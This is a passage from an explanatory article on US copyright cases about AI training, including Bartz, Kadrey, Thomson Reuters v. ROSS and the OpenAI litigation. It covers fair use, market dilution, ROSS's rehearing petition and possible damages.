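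In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement sets no precedent and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, so the authors' bargaining power came from the piracy claims.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over Meta's Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta. The plaintiffs' own expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

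Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use with its own purpose, whereas Chhabria thought Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama and judged the downloading in light of that purpose. Chhabria said the source of the books was relevant but did not change the result on the evidence he had. He left undecided a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

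Chhabria said that he had not declared Meta's conduct lawful. He wrote that these authors had "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one, market dilution, which is the harm to authors when AI output floods the market with competing works. He expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

### Where the three decisions agree and disagree

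The three outcomes are easy to reconcile because the courts made different findings. Both California judges found a new purpose and too little proof of harm. The Third Circuit found that ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw and was a rival seeking Westlaw's customers.

Alsup's view of piracy resembles the Third Circuit's view of copying because it is easier. Anthropic could have bought the books, but its chief executive had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup doubted that any company could show it needed to pirate a book it could have bought. ROSS likewise took the quicker route when a lawful one was open. But Alsup objected to the source of the copies, whereas the Third Circuit objected to using the headnotes in training at all.

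The reasoning is harder to reconcile. Alsup judged the training largely by what the model learned, while the Third Circuit judged it by the purpose of the finished product. For most uses of Claude, the two approaches lead to the same result, because help with a spreadsheet, for example, serves a different purpose from a thriller. But Claude can also write thrillers, and if a judge describes the ultimate purpose as giving people fiction to read, Anthropic's use begins to look like ROSS's.

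The rulings also differ on how much a developer may copy. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the judges thought it reasonable to copy whole books because models learn better from more and better text. The Third Circuit thought ROSS copied too much because it could have used the free judicial opinions instead. An author could now argue that a language model's developer likewise could have used the free text in the Common Pile. But the panel also relied on ROSS's lack of a transformative purpose, so this argument is weak unless a court also finds that the developer's purpose was not transformative.

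Alsup and the Third Circuit disagree most sharply about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of such works. He wrote that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition. The Third Circuit, however, counted customers lost to a competitor as harm, even though ROSS never showed those customers a headnote.

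### Market dilution

Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought the harm would depend on the kind of book. AI novels might have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but they could keep new writers like her from being noticed.

The difficulty is to say how much of the loss comes from copying any particular author's work. Suppose a romance novelist sold 10,000 books a year before AI novels reached the shops. All the figures here are invented:

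| What the developer trained on | Books she now sells a year |
|---|---|
| Everything, including her novels | 7,000 |
| Everything except her novels | 7,010 |
| No copyrighted novels by anyone | 9,500 |

The novelist lost ten sales if a judge considers only the copying of her own novels, and 2,500 if the judge considers the copying of all novels. *Campbell*'s test of widespread copying supports the larger comparison, but that comparison lets her complain about the use of books whose copyright she doesn't own. Sag makes a related objection in the OpenAI brief, where he calls individual rights a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". He does accept that indirect substitution might count as harm in an appropriate case.

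This problem was much smaller for Thomson Reuters because it owned all the copied headnotes and sold them in one product. Its loss also came from one known rival, while an author competing with many AI novels usually cannot tell which book a reader bought instead.

The AI Coalition for Data Integrity urged the Third Circuit to recognise market dilution and argued that both California judges had misapplied *Warhol*. The panel found a direct substitute for Westlaw, so it could rule for Thomson Reuters without relying on the theory. Its reasoning still helps authors who claim market dilution. Opponents of the theory often argue that the fourth factor covers only products that deliver the original's protected expression to users. On that view ROSS should have won the factor, because its users never saw a headnote, but it lost. A judge who follows the Third Circuit would need another reason to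 reject market dilution, such as the weak link between one author's book and that author's lost sales.

### Two ways to read the ruling

*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners. The group later filed a brief against OpenAI (Copyright Alliance, 2026). Citing the Third Circuit's decision, it argued that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not decide the case anyway. It also argued that *Warhol* had undermined the older fair use decisions OpenAI relies on, and that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* do not help the company.

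Developers have good reasons to worry. Their simplest defence has been that a machine learning from a text is doing something different in kind from a person reading it. The Third Circuit accepted that training made, at most, a slight difference to ROSS's use. If other courts agree, each developer will have to defend its actual products, some of which do the same job as the works they were trained on. Other judges are also likely to give an appeals court's opinion more weight than those of two trial judges in California.

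After the 2025 trial ruling, the law firm Patterson Belknap predicted that generative AI companies would distinguish their own products from a tool that directly competed with Westlaw. The appeals court's opinion makes that distinction easier to draw, because its findings on purpose, need and market harm all depended on facts about ROSS. Without direct competition, the first fair use factor would look quite different, which would weaken the findings on the amount taken and on lost licence fees.

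The narrower reading seems right for most pairs of developer and author. A company that trains a general model on a gardening memoir is not trying to win the memoir's readers. But whether a company is a "direct competitor" should be judged separately for each author. OpenAI does not compete with most of the authors whose work it has copied, yet it may well compete with some, and the ruling gives those copyright owners a much better argument than they had before.

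### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The largest test of these arguments so far is before Sidney Stein, a federal trial judge in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023 and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases and sent them to Stein. The plaintiffs also include the novelists George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, *The Intercept*, and the digital publisher Ziff Davis.

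In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the companies copied works without a licence in order to build products that compete with the originals. Hendrix reports that on November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs from outsiders. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. Twenty-nine of the briefs support the plaintiffs, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither side.

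At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution, and only licensing drew more comment. The Association of American Publishers warned of a "flood of AI-generated books" built on its members' works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep a non-infringing AI-assisted romance off the market, even if readers choose it over *Bridgerton*. Authors Alliance, where Kang works, called dilution "ordinary competition". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sided with the publishers and treated OpenAI's unlicensed copying itself as a threat to competition.

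These briefs use the Third Circuit's decision in different arguments, and even someone who believes in fair use for AI training can find it useful. The Copyright Alliance uses it to argue about purpose. Sag, who supports neither party and thinks that training language models is highly transformative, cites it when discussing whether a developer obtained the works lawfully. That fits the facts, since ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw under false pretences.

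Stein must follow Second Circuit precedents, including *Google Books*, which helps OpenAI, and *Texaco*, which helps the publishers. The Third Circuit's ruling is most useful to the news companies, because ChatGPT, like a newspaper, can tell a user what happened in yesterday's budget vote. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT has many other uses and that nobody owns the facts of the vote. The ruling helps the novelists less, because few people treat ChatGPT as a replacement for *A Game of Thrones*. They may need to argue market dilution or prove that the model can reproduce their books.

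### A chatbot that answers legal questions

Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a chatbot whether the landlord in the invented case may sell Mrs Hale's piano. The chatbot answers that a landlord must first give written notice and wait thirty days.

If a developer copied Westlaw's headnotes to train a chatbot whose answers read much like headnotes, and sold it to law firms, the developer would almost certainly lose in the Third Circuit. The fact that the chatbot is generative would not help much and might even hurt, because its output would be closer to the copied work than ROSS's output was.

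A developer that trained the same chatbot on judicial opinions, with questions written by its own staff, would face no risk from the ruling because it would have copied nothing that Thomson Reuters owns. This would be true even though its chatbot might give the same answers as one trained on Thomson Reuters's material.

It is harder to say how the ruling applies to a general chatbot. Its developer might have copied a few thousand headnotes among billions of web pages, and most of its users never ask about the law. The panel's reasoning about the purpose of the use would favour the developer, though not strongly. If the company then sold a version to law firms and advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters would have nearly the same evidence of competition that it had against ROSS.

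### A news summariser

A newspaper might spend six months investigating a council contract, and an AI service might then copy the article within minutes and give its subscribers the findings in five sentences. Both products would tell people what the council did, so the panel's comparison of purposes would favour the newspaper. The summary may also be all that most readers want. This would be stronger evidence of substitution than anything Thomson Reuters had, because the service would deliver the substance of the article itself.

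The summariser has one argument that ROSS lacked. Anyone may use facts, and if only the newspaper has reported them, nobody can learn them without reading its article. That puts the summariser closer to the companies in the software cases than to ROSS.

That helps with a single exclusive story but much less with the daily news, which the service could gather by sending out reporters or paying for a wire service. The Second Circuit also rejected a fair use defence in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court thought this somewhat transformative but ruled against TVEyes because it was taking money that Fox could have earned from licences. A five-sentence summary copies far less than a ten-minute clip, and one that states only facts in new words may not infringe at all. The newspaper has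 a better claim against the copying the service does to produce its summaries. The Third Circuit's reasoning probably favours the newspaper on that claim, more clearly if the service copies each new article to summarise it than if it only trained on old ones.

### A general coding assistant

Training a coding assistant on public software has the best chance of the three of being found fair use. An assistant that learned from the code of an invoicing program helps somebody else write a game or a weather app, and a business that needs to send invoices would not buy the assistant instead of the program. The purposes therefore differ even under the Third Circuit's approach. Code is also functional, which helps the copier under the second factor.

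The weak point is that programmers have published a great deal of software under licences that let anyone reuse it, usually on condition that the user keeps the author's name and the licence notice. A developer that also copied restricted code would have to explain why the permitted code was not enough. If it ignored those licence conditions, it could face other claims too. The programmers who sued GitHub in 2022 over its Copilot assistant relied on licence terms and missing notices, and did not bring an ordinary infringement claim.

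The answer also depends on which work was copied. Suppose a website charges programmers for expert answers to coding questions, and the developer trains the assistant on those answers. Programmers who used to pay the site now ask the assistant. The developer would be in much the same position as ROSS with respect to the website, although the owner of the invoicing program would still have a weak case against the developer.

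## Responses to the ruling and the next steps in the case

The amicus briefs in the appeal show what each industry wanted before the decision. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists ten for ROSS, all from September 2025, and twelve for Thomson Reuters, all from November 2025. The Copyright Alliance and Authors Alliance both commented soon after the decision and supported the same sides as before.

### Copyright owners

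Thomson Reuters got nearly everything it asked for. It can keep training its own search tools on headnotes, while competitors in the Third Circuit would now take a serious risk by doing the same. But Thomson Reuters also relies on other companies' AI. In 2023 it paid $650 million for Casetext, whose legal assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A very broad reading of the ruling could make such models more expensive to build, and Thomson Reuters might then have to pay more for them.

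Disney, Universal and three other film studios supported Thomson Reuters, as did trade groups for record companies, music publishers and the news media. They have no stake in headnotes, but they own works that AI developers copy. By then Disney and Universal were suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and record companies had sued the music generators Suno and Udio. These owners can now cite an appeals court ruling that rejected a fair use defence of AI training.

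The Copyright Alliance also filed a brief for Thomson Reuters. In its overview of the briefs on that side, *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case Urge Application*, the group acknowledged that ROSS's technology differed from the kind behind large language models. Nine days after the ruling, Madigan wrote for the group that generative AI companies should be worried. The two statements are consistent, but the emphasis changed, which makes sense for a group whose members would gain little from a ruling limited to legal search engines.

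The Association of American Publishers had urged the court to affirm Bibas's decision against fair use. The association has since supported the publishers and authors suing OpenAI. RELX supported Thomson Reuters even though its Lexis service competes with Westlaw, probably because it values protection for its own headnotes more than permission to copy Westlaw's.

### The ruling's critics

Authors' groups disagreed. The Writers Guild of America West, whose members sell scripts, joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity in supporting Thomson Reuters. Authors Alliance, whose members care more about reaching readers, supported ROSS and thought Bibas's 2025 ruling got merger doctrine wrong. In a picture caption in its October 2 response, the group hoped the case would end with "only three judges getting merger doctrine spectacularly wrong". That would require the full Third Circuit or the Supreme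 Court to disagree with the panel.

According to Legal Tech Monitor's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025), many of ROSS's supporters relied on the title phrase, which comes from the Supreme Court's Georgia decision. They included the library associations and the Internet Archive, which signed the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief. Libraries pay for research databases and often depend on fair use, so they have reason to want narrow copyrights and broad exceptions. The Internet Archive lost its own fair use case in 2024, when the Second Circuit ruled for four publishers that had sued it in 2020 for lending scanned books.

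The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, filed a brief for ROSS with Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. According to *Diverse Amici Support ROSS at the Third Circuit* (2025), a post on the association's blog, Project DISCO, many of ROSS's supporters warned that copyright in short factual summaries could "privatize access to the law" and said that tools like ROSS's helped small firms and solo lawyers. Google and Meta don't need headnotes to build a chatbot, but authors are suing them over AI training, so they would lose if other courts adopted the panel's reasoning.

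The newer legal research companies that supported ROSS have more immediate reasons to worry, because some may want to do what ROSS did. Stanford Law School's announcement of their brief included a warning that stretching copyright this far would make legal information "more expensive and less available". That could happen if these companies have to pay for training questions they could otherwise have taken from Westlaw. But the ruling still lets them write their own questions from judicial opinions, so the extra cost may be modest.

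Matthew Sag was one of five law professors who filed a joint brief supporting ROSS. He has since cited the ruling against ROSS in his neutral brief in the OpenAI case.

### ROSS's petition to the full court

ROSS has more to lose than any of its supporters because it still hopes to reopen. In a 2025 press release from Pillsbury, its law firm at the time, ROSS predicted that the appeal would have "massive implications not just for our company".

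ROSS Intelligence's first public plan after losing was to "seek review by the Supreme Court." ChatGPT Is Eating the World published the company's statement on October 2, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

Five days later, ROSS told the Third Circuit that it would first ask for rehearing en banc, or reconsideration by the full court rather than a three-judge panel. A losing party normally has 14 days to do this, so the petition was due on October 13. ROSS asked for another 21 days, until November 3. PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026) reports that ROSS asked for more time because the case raises complex copyright issues and the decision is "the first appellate case to address" fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters did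 not oppose the extension.

In the petition, ROSS argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. IPWatchdog's *ROSS Intelligence Appeals Originality, Fair Use Rulings* (2025) reported a similar, earlier complaint from ROSS that neither of Bibas's summary-judgment opinions had answered the central question of the first fair use factor.

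ROSS's earlier briefs and its answers at the hearing show which questions it thought were the right ones:

| Issue | What the panel asked | What ROSS had wanted the court to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Did an editor choose which points of law to state, and how? | Did the editor add anything creative to the judge's words? |
| Purpose | What is the finished product for? | What did ROSS do with the headnotes? |
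| Need | Could ROSS have used the judicial opinions instead? | Did ROSS have a legitimate purpose? |
| Market harm | Was ROSS building a substitute for Westlaw? | Did ROSS give anyone a substitute for a headnote? |

ROSS's objection is strongest on market harm, because a rival that had written its own questions could also have been a substitute for Westlaw. It is weaker on whether ROSS needed the headnotes. The Supreme Court itself considered in *Warhol* whether the copier had a good reason to use the particular work, and ROSS conceded that it could have done without the headnotes. ROSS also has to show more than that the panel considered the wrong legal questions, because it could still lose if the full court considered the right ones.

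### How the full court decides whether to rehear a case

Federal rules discourage rehearings en banc, and the Third Circuit holds only a few a year. A party asking for one has to show that the panel's decision conflicts with a decision of the same court, the Supreme Court or another federal appeals court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance.

The ruling is the first appellate decision on AI training, which helps ROSS show that the case is important, but it also means that no other appeals court had reached the opposite result on the same question. ROSS could argue for a broader conflict by citing *Sony v. Connectix*, in which the Ninth Circuit found fair use even though the copier was a direct competitor. Within the Third Circuit, *UpCodes* is ROSS's best candidate for a conflicting decision, but Judge Restrepo wrote that opinion and was also on the panel that ruled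 against ROSS.

A majority of the active judges who can take part must vote for rehearing. The Third Circuit has 14 seats, but Bibas cannot vote because federal law bars a judge from hearing an appeal in a case he tried. If every other seat is filled and no other judge steps aside, ROSS needs seven of 13 votes. Active judges from the original panel can also vote, and judges rarely want to rehear their own decisions.

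Thomson Reuters may respond to the petition only if the court asks it to. The court ordinarily asks for a response before granting rehearing, so a request would be a mildly encouraging sign for ROSS.

The full Third Circuit has disagreed with a panel on originality before, in *Southco*, the case about screw part numbers. A panel ruled for the manufacturer in 2003, but the full court reheard the case and ruled for the copier in 2004. If the full court agreed to rehear ROSS's case, it would normally vacate the panel's opinion, and lawyers suing OpenAI and other developers could no longer cite that opinion as appellate precedent.

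### The route to the Supreme Court

A party normally has 90 days from an appeals court's judgment to ask the Supreme Court for review, which would have given ROSS until December 28, 2026. But if a party files a timely petition for rehearing and the court refuses it, the 90 days start from the refusal. ROSS therefore loses little beyond legal fees by asking the full Third Circuit first.

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases. It receives roughly 4,000 petitions a year and hears about 60. Four of the nine justices must vote to take a case, and the justices look mainly for important questions on which lower courts disagree. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are trial court decisions, so they are weaker grounds for review than a conflicting appellate decision would be.

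The unfinished trial is another obstacle, because the justices often wait until a lawsuit is over. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Court refused in 2015 to review a ruling that Java's labels were copyrightable, while fair use was still undecided in the lower courts. It accepted the case in 2019, after the appeals court had also rejected fair use, even though a trial on damages was still to come. ROSS is closer to Google's position in 2019, since the Third Circuit has decided both originality and fair use.

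The Court may also ask the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether it should take the case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted that "all eyes" would be on the Solicitor General's position. Such a request could give new importance to the Justice Department statement on AI that ROSS and Thomson Reuters argued about in September. But the Court does not have to follow the Solicitor General's advice. The Solicitor General recommended against hearing Google's case both times, and the justices took it the second time.

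### What is left for the trial court in Delaware

The trial cannot normally resume while the rehearing petition is pending, and ROSS could ask for a longer delay while it goes to the Supreme Court. If the panel's decision stands, these matters remain:

- whether some of the copyrights in the 2,243 headnotes have expired
- whether ROSS infringed any of the other 19,544 headnotes on Thomson Reuters's list, and whether it is responsible for its contractors' copying of them
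- whether ROSS copied the Key Number System or the editorial decisions in the 500 annotated opinions
- whether it unlawfully interfered with a contract
- what ROSS must pay or stop doing

ROSS would struggle to argue that copying the other headnotes was fair, because its contractors used them in the same way. It could argue that particular headnotes are not original or that nobody copied them. A jury that spent one minute on each of the 19,544 headnotes would need about 54 six-hour days, so the parties would have to agree on a sample or use some other shortcut. Thomson Reuters could also drop most of these claims, since it already has the ruling it wanted.

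If ROSS instead won on fair use, it would not be liable for using the headnotes in the memos, and most of the copyright trial would be unnecessary. The contract claim would remain, because fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement. A win on originality alone would also leave the claim over the Key Number System unresolved.

### Damages against a company that has closed

A copyright owner can seek its actual losses and the infringer's profits. To recover its losses, Thomson Reuters would have to show that the copying caused them, which would again raise the question of why law firms switched to ROSS. This time, Thomson Reuters would bear the burden of proof on that question. It might have trouble proving much, because many of ROSS's advertised advantages had nothing to do with headnotes.

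It could instead choose statutory damages, the award per work that Anthropic faced in *Bartz*, which needs no proof of loss. The total depends heavily on how the court counts works:

| Number of works | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum for wilful infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collection | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 2,243 separate headnotes | $1.7 million | $67.3 million | $336 million |

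The Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose. Some appeals courts make an exception for parts with their own economic value, such as single episodes of a television series.

Each side may therefore have to argue against its earlier position. ROSS told the appeals court that nobody buys a single headnote, an argument that failed on market harm but would help it here. Thomson Reuters answered that it sells headnotes together as part of Westlaw, which makes them look like one collection. Both could quote Bibas, who held that the headnotes are a compilation and that each one is also a work. If Thomson Reuters has several registered collections, the total would be higher but still far below the figures for separate headnotes.

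Thomson Reuters is unlikely to collect a large award, because ROSS closed its platform in 2021 and was already short of money in 2025. A court order could matter more. Thomson Reuters could ask Bibas to forbid ROSS from using the memos, and perhaps the ranking model it trained on them. ROSS would then need new training questions, obtained without copying Westlaw's headnotes, before it could reopen.
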